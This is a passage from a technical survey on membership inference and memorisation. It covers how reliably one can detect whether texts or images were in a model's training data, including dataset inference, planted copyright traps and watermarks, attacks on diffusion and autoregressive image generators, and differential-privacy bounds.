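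Fine-tuning doesn't always expose training data that much. Shilov and colleagues' attack detected traps inserted only once with an AUC of just 0.59. It used one reference model, whereas Liu and colleagues trained many. Shilov and colleagues also note that the result depended heavily on the learning rate, which they had set low. A developer can therefore reduce the risk to some extent by lowering the learning rate, though the model will probably learn less.

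The best evidence on model size comes from Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They fine-tuned five Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for one epoch on the same million sequences of 128 tokens each. The smallest model therefore had about 0.25 training tokens per parameter, and the largest about 0.01. A sequence counted as memorised if a model completed its next 50 tokens exactly after fine-tuning but not before.

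| Fine-tuning data | Growth of memorisation with parameters $N$ | 95% interval for the exponent | Effect of ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | $N^{0.43}$ | 0.15 to 0.72 | 2.7 times as much |
| Chats with an AI assistant | $N^{0.39}$ | 0.15 to 0.63 | 2.5 times as much |
| Web pages | $N^{0.83}$ | 0.74 to 0.92 | 6.8 times as much |

Memorisation grew with model size on all three datasets, though more slowly than the number of parameters. The exponents for code and chats are very uncertain because each curve has only five points and the two largest models had one training run each. The largest model memorised between 93% and 95% of the sequences that the smallest model memorised, so increasing the size mostly added new sequences rather than replacing the old ones.

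Part of the growth may come from what the larger models could do before fine-tuning. A large model often gives a new passage a fairly high probability already, so a small increase from fine-tuning can be enough for the model to complete it exactly. Borkar and colleagues excluded passages that the original model could already complete, but not those it could almost complete. The exponents therefore describe the growth in what an attacker can extract after fine-tuning, which isn't necessarily the growth in the membership gap.

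Repetition also mattered in fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues compared memorised sequences with others that had started at about the same loss and responded similarly to one training step. In most cases, the memorised sequences shared far more eight-token strings with the rest of the fine-tuning data than the others did. For one group of mathematical web pages, the median number of matches was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others.

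Because these patterns are regular, Borkar and colleagues could predict before fine-tuning a model which sequences it would memorise. Their classifier uses measurements from the original model, such as its loss on a sequence and how much one training step lowers that loss. With three models, the 1% of web sequences it ranked as riskiest contained more than 90% of those the model later memorised. For code, the figure was only about 30%.

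A developer can use this ranking to remove risky text before training. Leaving out the riskiest 10% of the code reduced the share that Qwen-2.5 1.5B memorised from 3.7% to 1.9%, while leaving out a random 10% hardly changed it. The model's general performance suffered very little. But the classifier predicts only exact recitation, so a text it ranks as safe could still be easy to identify as a member.

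## Can training on a whole collection be detected when one document cannot?

Authors and publishers often have many texts to test, such as a newspaper's thousands of articles or the hundreds of passages in a single novel. If training on each text leaves a faint trace, averaging over many texts makes it easier to separate from noise. This is why Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs of documents to detect training in OLMo 2, although they could seldom tell whether a single document had been used.

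### Why pooling helps

Suppose again that member and non-member scores form bell curves whose means lie $d$ standard deviations apart. Averaging the scores of $m$ independent documents leaves the distance between the means unchanged but divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{m}$. The separation therefore grows to $d\sqrt{m}$, and

$$\text{AUC}_m = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

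With the exact counterfactual as reference, the AUC for one OLMo 2 document was 0.767, which corresponds to a $d$ of 1.03. For 10 documents, the formula gives an AUC of 0.989, and Banaei and colleagues measured 0.949. For 20 documents, the formula gives a $d$ of 4.6 and an AUC of 0.999, and they measured 0.990.

They drew the documents in each group independently, so the shortfall must have another cause, probably that the scores aren't normally distributed. A few documents with extreme scores hardly affect the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but they make an average much noisier. Calculating $d$ directly from the scores avoids this problem. Training lowered the loss by 0.0221 nats per token on average, and the scores of held-out documents had a standard deviation of 0.0286, so $d$ is about 0.77. The formula then gives 0.958 for 10 documents and 0.993 for 20, close to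 the measured values.

Real collections are less convenient, because texts by one author share subjects and style. If a fraction $\rho$ of the variance in scores is common to the whole collection, averaging can't remove it, and the separation becomes

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/m}}.$$

With $d = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, 20 documents give a separation of 2.6 instead of 4.5, and no number of documents can raise it above 3.2.

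A systematic difference between the collection and the comparison texts does more harm, because pooling amplifies it along with the signal from training. This happened when Banaei and colleagues compared arXiv papers with StackExchange posts. A developer may also have trained on only part of the collection. If it used half, the separation between the collection and the comparison texts halves, and the claimant needs four times as many documents.

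### How dataset inference works

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, developed a test for whole collections that needs no closely matched reference model. They imagine a writer who suspects a company of training on her published work and who also has comparable unpublished texts, such as rejected drafts. A neutral arbiter gets access to the model's losses and then proceeds as follows:

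1. The arbiter splits both the suspect texts and the unpublished texts into a part A and a part B.
2. For every text in part A, the arbiter computes 52 membership scores. These include the loss, Min-K%, the zlib ratio, comparisons with reference models, and changes in loss after adding typos or swapping in synonyms.
3. A linear regression learns which weighted combination of scores best separates the suspect texts in part A from the unpublished ones.
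4. The arbiter applies these weights to part B, which gives each text one number, and runs a t-test on whether the suspect texts look more like members on average.

The last step needs separate texts because 52 adjustable weights will always fit some accidental difference in part A. The weights also need to be learned anew for each collection, since no single score worked on every kind of text.

The arbiter repeats the procedure with ten random splits and combines the p-values:

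$$p = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i).$$

This is a strict rule. Ten p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.40, and the ten must average at most about 0.01 for the combined value to fall below 0.1, the threshold Maini and colleagues chose.

They tested the method on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, comparing 1,000 training texts with 1,000 held-out texts from each of the Pile's 20 sources. The p-value was below 0.001 for 19 sources and 0.01 for the other, PubMed Central. For more than half the sources, about 100 texts were enough to detect training. When they compared two halves of the held-out data, the p-values ranged from 0.58 to 1, so there were no false alarms.

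That last check cannot detect errors caused by differences between the training and held-out texts that existed before training, because it compares two random halves of the same held-out set, which can differ only by chance. Comparing the training and held-out texts using a model that never trained on the Pile would test for such errors.

### From sentences to collections

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to score any amount of text, which let them measure AUCs at different scales. They combined ten membership scores and tested the results on the Pile. The table gives AUCs for Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. A "paragraph" here is any text that fits in the model's context window of 2,048 tokens.

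| Amount of text | arXiv | Wikipedia | Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence (about 43 tokens) | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| Paragraph | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.514 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.513 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.850 | 0.709 |

Scoring whole documents helped most on arXiv, where documents average about 14,000 tokens and so contain several paragraphs to pool. Wikipedia pages in the Pile average only about 700 tokens, so scoring the whole page adds little.

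Puerto and colleagues found that pooling paragraphs helped only if the AUC for single paragraphs was above about 0.51. At 0.51, collections had AUCs between 0.5 and 0.65, and at 0.53, between 0.6 and 0.9. Under the square-root rule, even 500 independent paragraphs should have given 0.71 and 0.95, so these collections also fall short of it.

Puerto and colleagues' figures for collections are also noisy. On Hacker News, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.34 across five random seeds. The Pile has few held-out documents per source (4,800 for arXiv), so they built 1,000 overlapping collections from the same small pool. Any accidental difference between the pools of members and non-members then appears in all the collections. With 2,000 documents in each pool, an accidental difference of typical size would move the AUC for collections of 500 from 0.5 to about 0.69 or 0.31, even if the model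 had trained on none of the documents. Such a difference could explain many of the results, but the arXiv result is too high and too stable.

Fine-tuning data gave clearer results. Puerto and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B for four more epochs on held-out Wikipedia pages, then detected collections of 500 pages with an AUC of 0.997. For Phi-2, a small model fine-tuned on question-answering data, the AUC rose from 0.793 for one question to 0.993 for sets of 20. The Phi-2 test still classified a set as training data when a fifth of the questions were non-members, but it did so only about half the time when half were non-members.

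### What a valid false-positive rate requires

A low p-value proves little unless the comparison texts show how the model would have treated the suspect texts without training on them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can establish this after the fact for a commercial model. Measuring the false-positive rate directly would require training the model many times without the suspect texts and counting how often the test still indicates that it trained on them. An outsider knows neither the rest of the training data nor the exact recipe, and could not afford the computation.

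Claimants can estimate a test's false positive rate by running it on texts known not to be in the training data. The estimate is valid only if these non-members do not differ systematically from the suspect texts, except possibly in membership. Texts written after the model was trained differ in date, which is the flaw that undermined the WikiMIA benchmark. Choosing suspect texts from just before the cutoff date and non-members from just after it reduces this difference. But a developer whose data ends in April 2023 may have last collected a particular website in 2022, in which case none of the suspect texts from that site are members. Some developers also add data from after the official cutoff, so a supposed non-member may be a member.

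Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts as the comparison text, which avoids the problem of dates. But a final version is usually more polished than its drafts, and publishing it changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model that had not trained on the novels would still give "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because it would have trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about them. Comparing the published text with the Leo Osborne version would wrongly suggest that the developer had trained the model on the books.

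This objection is hard to answer for a famous novel. It is weaker for a routine local news story, because few people quote one, so publishing it should barely affect the rest of the web. The claimant still couldn't measure that small effect, and a court would presumably want a number. The objection doesn't apply to experiments in which researchers choose at random what to include in the training data.

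### Planting random marks before publication

Zhang and colleagues' main remedy is to create the comparison texts at random before publication. A publisher makes a list of $N$ meaningless strings, picks one at random, and hides it in an article's web page. Later, the publisher ranks all $N$ strings by the model's loss. If the developer didn't train on the article, the losses can't depend on which string the publisher picked, so the chosen string is equally likely to land at any rank. Accusing the developer only if it ranks among the lowest $k$ therefore gives

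$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}.$$

With 1,000 strings and $k = 10$, the false-positive rate is at most 1%, whatever the model's size, data or training recipe. The string has to be meaningless and hidden so that nobody will quote it.

This guarantees few false accusations, but the test may still miss real training. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) measured how many copies of a mark are needed to detect it. They hid computer-generated passages in thousands of old books, one passage per book, and a partner team included the books in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. Existing methods could hardly detect books without traps (AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524). The table gives the AUC for traps, with Llama 2 7B as a reference model.

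| Copies in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

The model was trained on the books twice, so 1,000 copies meant 2,000 exposures. Passages that were less predictable to Llama 2 were easier to detect, with AUCs of about 0.8 for the least predictable and 0.65 for the most predictable.

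A thousand copies of a 100-token passage would ruin a novel for readers, but a website can hide them in code that browsers don't display. A publisher could also pool traps from different works. By the square-root rule, ten independent traps with an AUC of 0.748 each would together reach an AUC of about 0.98. Deduplication is a more serious threat to the traps. Shilov and colleagues tested altered copies meant to survive it, but they leave open whether other kinds of filtering would remove them.

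Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, spread one random watermark across a whole collection. The watermark is either a string of random characters added to every document or a random pattern of letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets, which readers won't notice. They compare the model's loss on this watermark with its losses on many random watermarks they never published, and measure the difference in standard deviations.

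Marking more documents lowered the loss on the mark, though in the small models tested the benefit had mostly levelled off by 200 documents. Longer strings helped detection by making the losses on unused marks less variable. When several owners used lookalike letters, their marks weakened one another, but random strings barely interfered with each other.

Wei and colleagues tested detection on BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and public training data. Web pages about programming often contain hashes, long codes that look random and so resemble a planted string. Hashes that occurred at least 90 times in BLOOM's data were reliably detectable, with losses at least two standard deviations below those of random codes. The loss for one 128-character hash was more than ten standard deviations below those of random codes after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed over 100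 to give strong results. Two long hashes occurred many times but gave weak results because most of the copies were in one document, so they appeared in fewer separate training steps.

Detecting a mark required 90 copies in BLOOM and a thousand in CroissantLLM. The kind of mark probably explains some of the difference, since a random code is more surprising than generated prose. BLOOM also had only about 2 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,300 for CroissantLLM. Many current models are closer to CroissantLLM in this respect, so detecting a mark in them would probably take more than 90 copies.

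A publisher can also choose at random between several versions of the same text. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) does this with watermarked rephrasings, which preserve the meaning but may introduce errors. None of these methods helps with texts that are already public.

### Drafts and synthetic comparison texts

For texts without a planted mark, a claimant must find or make comparison texts. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) show in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* that finding them is hard. They shuffled one blogger's posts, fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them, and ran dataset inference on two groups of posts that the model had not trained on. With five snippets from each post, the test gave a false positive with a p-value of 0.002, and with ten or more, the p-value was below 0.001. A classifier without access to the model could barely tell the two groups apart,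 with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.59.

Part of the problem may be that the t-test treats snippets as independent evidence even though many come from the same post. One post about an unusual topic can supply 25 similar scores. Treating each post as a single observation might reduce the false alarms, but it would leave the claimant with far fewer observations.

Zhao and colleagues generate the comparison texts. They train a language model on part of the suspect collection and have it write new endings for passages from the rest. Paraphrases by GPT-4 were unsuitable because a classifier could distinguish them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. They train one classifier to separate real from generated endings using the text alone, and another using both the text and the membership scores. If the second does significantly better, the membership scores presumably reflect training on the collection.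 They report that this method detects training on collections ranging from one person's blog to Wikipedia, with few false positives.

An independent test was much less encouraging. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested both versions of dataset inference on four Pile sources and four sizes of Pythia, using 2,000 documents from each set. The original version, which used real held-out texts from the same source, detected training in 12 of 16 cases and raised no false alarms in 16 others. The version with synthetic texts detected training in none of the 16 cases and raised four false alarms. Zarzecki and colleagues think 2,000 documents are too few to train a good text generator. Across all their experiments, which also covered a third method and models with up to 27 billion parameters, only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. When they compared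 the training and test questions of the same benchmark, ordinary differences between the two sometimes caused the original version to falsely detect training.

These tests also need the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) proposes a method that uses only the model's output text, but the claimant must fine-tune the model on part of the suspect collection.

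### Does model size change the result?

Few experiments run the same collection test on models of different sizes, and most of those that do use Pythia. Maini and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. With 500 texts per source, p-values generally fell as the models grew. They were also lower for models trained on data that still contained duplicates.

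Puerto and colleagues' AUCs for collections of 500 documents show the same direction:

| Source | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.718 | 0.943 |
| Wikipedia | 0.665 | 0.850 |
| Hacker News | 0.686 | 0.709 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 0.544 | 0.615 |
| US patents | 0.512 | 0.609 |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 0.511 | 0.551 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.520 | 0.550 |
| GitHub | 0.479 | 0.497 |

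The AUC is higher for the larger model on all eight sources, but most of the increases are small compared with the variation between seeds. The increase is clearest for arXiv. If the square-root rule held exactly, the smaller model would need about 7.5 times as many papers to match the larger model's AUC.

Zarzecki and colleagues got identical verdicts from the original test at all four model sizes, from 0.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. This is consistent with the trend, because the measurement behind a yes-or-no verdict can change without crossing the threshold.

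The watermark experiments avoid doubts about the comparison texts because the mark that goes into the training data is chosen at random. Wei and colleagues put the same 80-character string in 256 documents and trained models of different sizes on up to 12 billion tokens. With the data fixed, the watermark was easier to detect in larger models. As the data grew, detection weakened in a model with 70 million parameters, but the loss on the watermark hardly changed in one with 410 million. When they increased both parameters and data up to sixfold, the watermark remained easy to detect. These models are very small by current standards, and nobody seems to have tested the same marks in much larger models trained on identical data.

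## Do diffusion and other image generators follow the same pattern?

Many popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains.

To train one, the developer takes an image $x$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$, in an amount that depends on a randomly chosen timestep $t$. The model $f$ receives the mixture and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error:

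$$\mathcal{L}(x,t,\varepsilon) = \big\lVert \varepsilon - f\big(\sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,\; t\big)\big\rVert^2 .$$

As $t$ rises, $a_t$ falls from 1 (only the image) to 0 (only noise). Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the image underneath, so a model tends to make smaller errors on images it trained on than on other images, a difference called the membership gap.

### An attack on the denoising error

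A diffusion model has no single loss for an image, because the error depends on the timestep and the random noise added. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) tested LiRA at different timesteps on small models trained on CIFAR-10 and found that it worked best between timesteps 50 and 300 out of 1,000. The paper suggests that denoising is easy for any image when there is less noise than this, and too hard even for training images when there is more.

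Their strongest attack goes like this:

1. The attacker adds noise to the image at timestep 100 and records the model's error.
2. The attacker repeats this with other draws of noise and with the image flipped left to right, then averages the errors.
3. The attacker makes the same measurement on reference models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and compares the errors as in LiRA for text.

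The averaging in step 2 matters because a single draw of noise may happen to be easy or hard to predict. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, averaging helped raise the share of members identified from 7% to 44%.

Other attacks don't need reference models. *SecMI*, from *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023), compares the target model's errors at individual denoising steps, on the assumption that they are smaller for members.

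### Strong results on small training sets

Even without the averaging, LiRA identified over 70% of members at a 1% false-positive rate on the CIFAR-10 models. Nasr and colleagues report less than 20% for classifiers trained on the same images and suggest that longer training explains part of the difference. The plain loss attack was much weaker, and *Privacy Threats in Stable Diffusion Models* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.613 for it.

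As training went on and the pictures improved, the share of members the attack identified at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%. Nasr and colleagues worry that better diffusion models will therefore be less private. But they compared one kind of model at different points in its training, so the later versions had also trained on each image many more times.

*Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports even more successful attacks on faces and medical images, identifying every member at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Attacks became harder as the number of training images grew.

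### Clean tests on Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's training images come from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and its developers set none aside for testing. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023) therefore built a benchmark, LAION-mi, in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*. Its members come from the English-language part of LAION that the model trained on, while its non-members come from another part, whose captions were machine-translated into English.

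They first removed non-members that resembled any English-language LAION image too closely, which eliminated about 75% of them. Because of the translated captions, a simple classifier could still tell the two groups apart with 90% accuracy. So they trained classifiers to recognise members and kept only the members that every classifier mistook for non-members. After three rounds, a new classifier did hardly better than guessing.

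After filtering, the loss attack identified 1.9% of members on Stable Diffusion v1.4 at a 1% false-positive rate, and the best attack identified 2.5%. An attack that used only generated images, without access to the model's internals, identified 0.35%, which is worse than chance. A slight difference in captions remained after the filtering, so part of the 2.5% may reflect that difference rather than training.

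Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on 633 pictures of Pokémon and repeated the attacks. The loss attack identified 81% of members, and the best attack 99.5%, so flaws in the attacks can't fully explain their failure on LAION-mi. The attacks succeeded here because the fine-tuning set was small, much as they do with language models.

*Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) shows how much a distribution shift can inflate the results. Earlier tests of SecMI and a similar attack, PIA, on Stable Diffusion took members from LAION and non-members from MS-COCO, a separate collection of photographs. Liang and You's benchmark, CopyMark, includes this comparison and one in which both groups come from LAION. The table shows results for three loss-based attacks, each tested on 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members of Stable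 Diffusion v1.5.

| Attack | AUC, COCO non-members | TPR at 1% FPR, COCO | AUC, LAION non-members | TPR at 1% FPR, LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 0.699 | 28.9% | 0.523 | 1.3% |
| PIA | 0.762 | 31.2% | 0.535 | 1.3% |
| PFAMI | 0.587 | 21.2% | 0.510 | 1.6% |

On the COCO comparison, an image classifier with no access to Stable Diffusion did better than any of these attacks. On new images, it recognised 90% of members and mislabelled 12% of non-members.

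With 2,500 images in each group, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.008, so the slightly above-chance results for SecMI and PIA on LAION are probably not accidental. They could reflect a faint membership signal or a remaining difference between the groups. On Kohaku-XL, a model fine-tuned for one epoch on 5.2 million comic images, all three attacks had AUCs between 0.498 and 0.505.

CopyMark also covers attacks that train a classifier on features from inside the model, such as its gradients. One of these labelled 70% of new LAION members and 27% of non-members as members. The blind image classifier labelled 46% and 39%, so the attack picked up something that the images alone did not reveal. This might have been membership, though translated captions could also have affected the features. On Kohaku-XL, the attack labelled 57% of members and 42% of non-members as members, compared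 with 42% and 31% for the blind classifier. These margins are similar, at 15 and 11 points, so most of the attack's apparent success on Kohaku-XL could come from a difference between the images.

Nobody appears to have run LiRA on Stable Diffusion. Dubiński and colleagues estimate that training one such model costs $600,000, and the attack requires dozens. Comparing results for Stable Diffusion with those for CIFAR-10 models therefore exaggerates the effect of the training data, because the CIFAR-10 results come from a stronger attack.

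*DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) presents an attack that needs as few as two queries to the model, and at most as many as older attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identifies up to three times as many members as earlier attacks. It considers both how accurately the model reconstructs the candidate image and how close other training images are to it. Do and Alabi tested the attack on CIFAR, STL10-U, CelebA and ImageNet, which are all far smaller than LAION, so their results don't show whether it would succeed on a model like Stable Diffusion.

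### Why memorisation starts late

In principle, a diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would reproduce only its training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied why real models usually don't. They trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces and regularly checked the quality and originality of their output. They counted a generated face as memorised if its closest training image was less than a third as far away as the second closest.

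The models with 4 million parameters produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of dataset size. Copies began to appear much later, after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,024 training images, none of the generated faces were copies after 190,000 steps, but 47% were copies after 1.62 million steps.

In a larger dataset, each image usually comes up less often during training, which might by itself explain the delay. To rule this out, Bonnaire and colleagues also trained models on every image at every step, so that after a given number of steps each image had been used the same number of times, whatever the size of the dataset. The delay still grew in proportion to the number of images.

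Their explanation is that networks learn smooth functions first. A smooth function is enough to produce convincing new faces, but reproducing the training images requires a much more jagged one, which the network learns only after far more training.

Loss was almost identical on training images and new images at first, but the two separated some time before the model first produced copies of training images. An attacker with good reference models might therefore detect training images while the model's output still looks original. This may be why leakage on CIFAR-10 grew while image quality was still improving.

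The results suggest that the average image should leave little trace in a large model that stops training early. Stable Diffusion v1.4 trained for about 1.2 million steps. At 300 steps per image, memorisation of a dataset of 600 million images would start at 180 billion steps. That figure is not a real estimate, because Bonnaire and colleagues used a simple training method, and the more common Adam method reached both stages in far fewer steps on artificial data. Varied web images may also take longer to learn than faces. Still, 180 billion steps is about 150,000 times the length of Stable Diffusion's training.

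### What a wider network changes

Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the network's width, producing models with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. Doubling the width halved the time it took to reach both good image quality and memorisation. The table gives approximate step counts calculated from their formulas.

| Parameters | Good images | Memorisation with 1,024 images | Memorisation with 4,096 images |
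|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 190,000 | 610,000 | 2.5 million |
| 4 million | 94,000 | 310,000 | 1.2 million |
| 16 million | 47,000 | 150,000 | 610,000 |

If a developer trains every model for 200,000 steps on 1,024 images, only the largest starts to memorise them, but none does if the developer stops training each model once it generates good images. Whether a larger model is riskier therefore depends on whether the developer stops its training earlier.

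If the training set exceeds a certain number of images, a model of a given size cannot memorise them individually, however long it trains. This threshold rises with the number of parameters and resembles the capacity limit that Morris and colleagues measured in language models. But the image result comes from only three sizes of a very small network, which is not much evidence about models with billions of parameters.

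### Duplicated images are the ones that come back out

Stable Diffusion can nevertheless reproduce some of its training images. Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in all. Different random starting noise normally produces different pictures, so they flagged a caption when at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. By a strict measure of pixel distance, they recovered 94 training images.

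Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. The search covered only duplicated images, so it can't show how much rarer extraction is for images without duplicates. A separate search through the 10,000 most unusual images extracted none.

The same attack recovered a larger share of the images it targeted from Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, than from Stable Diffusion, which has 890 million. It recovered 23 of Imagen's 1,000 most duplicated training images and 3 of the 500 most unusual, each of which appeared only once in the training data. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Imagen's size, but note that Imagen also trained for longer on a smaller dataset. The rates for duplicated images also aren't directly comparable, because Imagen's top 1,000 were more heavily duplicated, on average, than the top 350,000 used for Stable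 Diffusion.

Duplicates can make membership inference harder on images too. The CIFAR-10 images whose membership was hardest to determine with LiRA all had an identical copy in the dataset, which the model could have trained on instead.

Extraction from small models depends less on duplicates. Nasr and colleagues generated about a million pictures from 16 CIFAR-10 models and recovered 1,280 training images, about 2.5% of the dataset. They needed access to the training set to recognise these images. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a way to find candidate training images in a single trained model, using only the model's behaviour as it adds and removes noise.

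### Pooled tests on diffusion models

*CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) applies dataset inference to diffusion models, adding new features to the scores from existing attacks. It reports that an owner with as few as 70 images can establish with more than 99% confidence that a model trained on them. As with text, the owner also needs comparable images that the developer did not use.

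Seventy images is the best case. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison by some of the same researchers, reports that detecting training data in diffusion models trained on ImageNet required at least 200 images.

### Image generators that predict tokens

Kowalczuk and colleagues focused on image autoregressive models, which work much more like language models. An encoder turns each picture into tokens, and the model learns to predict tokens from earlier ones. VAR models predict a coarse version of the picture and then finer ones, while RAR models predict tokens in an order that varies during training.

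All the models were trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared 10,000 of those images with 10,000 from ImageNet's validation set. The models can predict an image with or without its category label, and the improved attacks measure how much the label changes the prediction.

| Model | Parameters | Epochs | AUC, plain loss attack | TPR at 1% FPR, best attack | Images for a pooled test |
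|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d16 | 310M | 200 | 0.524 | 3.1% | 100 |
| VAR-d20 | 600M | 250 | 0.545 | 9.3% | 20 |
| VAR-d24 | 1.0B | 300 | 0.596 | 25.4% | 7 |
| VAR-d30 | 2.1B | 350 | 0.755 | 94.6% | 4 |
| RAR-B | 261M | 400 | 0.549 | 4.3% | 80 |
| RAR-L | 462M | 400 | 0.580 | 8.7% | 30 |
| RAR-XL | 955M | 400 | 0.656 | 26.1% | 20 |
| RAR-XXL | 1.5B | 400 | 0.744 | 49.8% | 8 |

Detection rises sharply with size in the VAR family, but its larger models also trained for more epochs. The RAR family is better evidence about size, because all four models trained on the same images for 400 epochs. The share of members identified rose from 4% in the smallest RAR model to 50% in the largest, which has about six times as many parameters.

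A weak attack would have missed most of this increase. On the same RAR models, the plain loss attack's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose only from 1.8% to 5.7%.

Training images were also easier to extract from larger models. Kowalczuk and colleagues gave each model the first tokens of 5,000 promising training images and had it generate the rest. They recovered 698 images from VAR-d30 and 36 from RAR-XXL, but none from the smaller models in either family. This attack requires having part of each image already, so these counts can't be compared directly with the 94 images extracted from Stable Diffusion.

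### Do diffusion models leak less?

The eight diffusion models in the main comparison were also trained on ImageNet, and no attack identified more than 6.4% of their members at a 1% false-positive rate. A third autoregressive family, MAR, which uses a small diffusion model to produce its tokens, leaked much less than the other two. As MAR grew from 208 to 942 million parameters, the best attack's true-positive rate rose only from 2.1% to 3.4%.

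Kowalczuk and colleagues think the difference is partly inherent. An autoregressive model gives a probability for every token, so each image provides many separate pieces of evidence, whereas a diffusion model's errors at different timesteps are strongly correlated. An autoregressive model also learns from many predictions about an image in each training update.

A plain loss attack was run on every model to check that the result didn't depend on using different attacks. The diffusion models had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.50, and the autoregressive models between 0.51 and 0.75. This was hardly a fair test, because it measured each diffusion model's loss at a random timestep with one draw of noise. Choosing the timestep and averaging over draws had made a large difference on CIFAR-10.

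The correlation between model size and the attack's TPR was 0.93 across the eleven autoregressive models but only 0.11 across the eight diffusion models, where the length of training mattered more. But the diffusion models had different designs and training schedules, and only one had more than 742 million parameters, so this comparison could easily have missed an effect of size.

### How closely images match text

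In token-based image generators, as in language models, more parameters make members easier to detect when the data is fixed, but the scaling law for text doesn't predict the size of the effect. At 256 tokens per image, ImageNet gives RAR-B about 1.3 training tokens per parameter and RAR-XXL about 0.2. At those ratios, the law predicts F1 scores of about 0.91 and 0.99 for a loss attack, but the measured AUCs were only 0.55 and 0.74, even after 400 epochs. RAR's changing token order may be one reason, since the model is rarely trained on exactly the same prediction twice.

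Diffusion models match the pattern well on training data and duplicates, but the effect of model size is unproven. Small training sets and many epochs make members easy to detect, huge datasets make them hard to detect, and heavily duplicated images are the easiest to extract. No one has yet tested a strong attack on large diffusion models of several sizes, all trained on the same images. Such an experiment would need to compare the models both after the same number of training steps and at the same image quality, because Bonnaire and colleagues' results suggest that larger models would memorise more at equal steps but not at equal quality.

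## What can a privacy audit conclude from a weak attack?

A privacy audit is meant to measure how much an attacker could learn about any one person in the training data, but an attack gives only a lower bound on that amount. On the largest RAR image generator, for example, a plain loss attack identified about 6% of the training images at a 1% false-positive rate, while a stronger attack identified half of them. A developer who ran only the loss attack might have reported that the model was fairly private.

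### Differential privacy limits every attack

Differential privacy is a guarantee that limits how much any one example can change a trained model's behaviour. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that are identical except that one of them also contains one extra person's data. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

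$$P[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(x')\in S] + \delta .$$

Now let $S$ be all the models that would lead an attacker to call this person a member. If $x$ is the dataset with the person in it, the probability on the left is the attack's true-positive rate for that person, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR} + \delta .$$

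This holds for every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for rare failures. If it is close to zero, $\varepsilon$ limits an attacker as follows:

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
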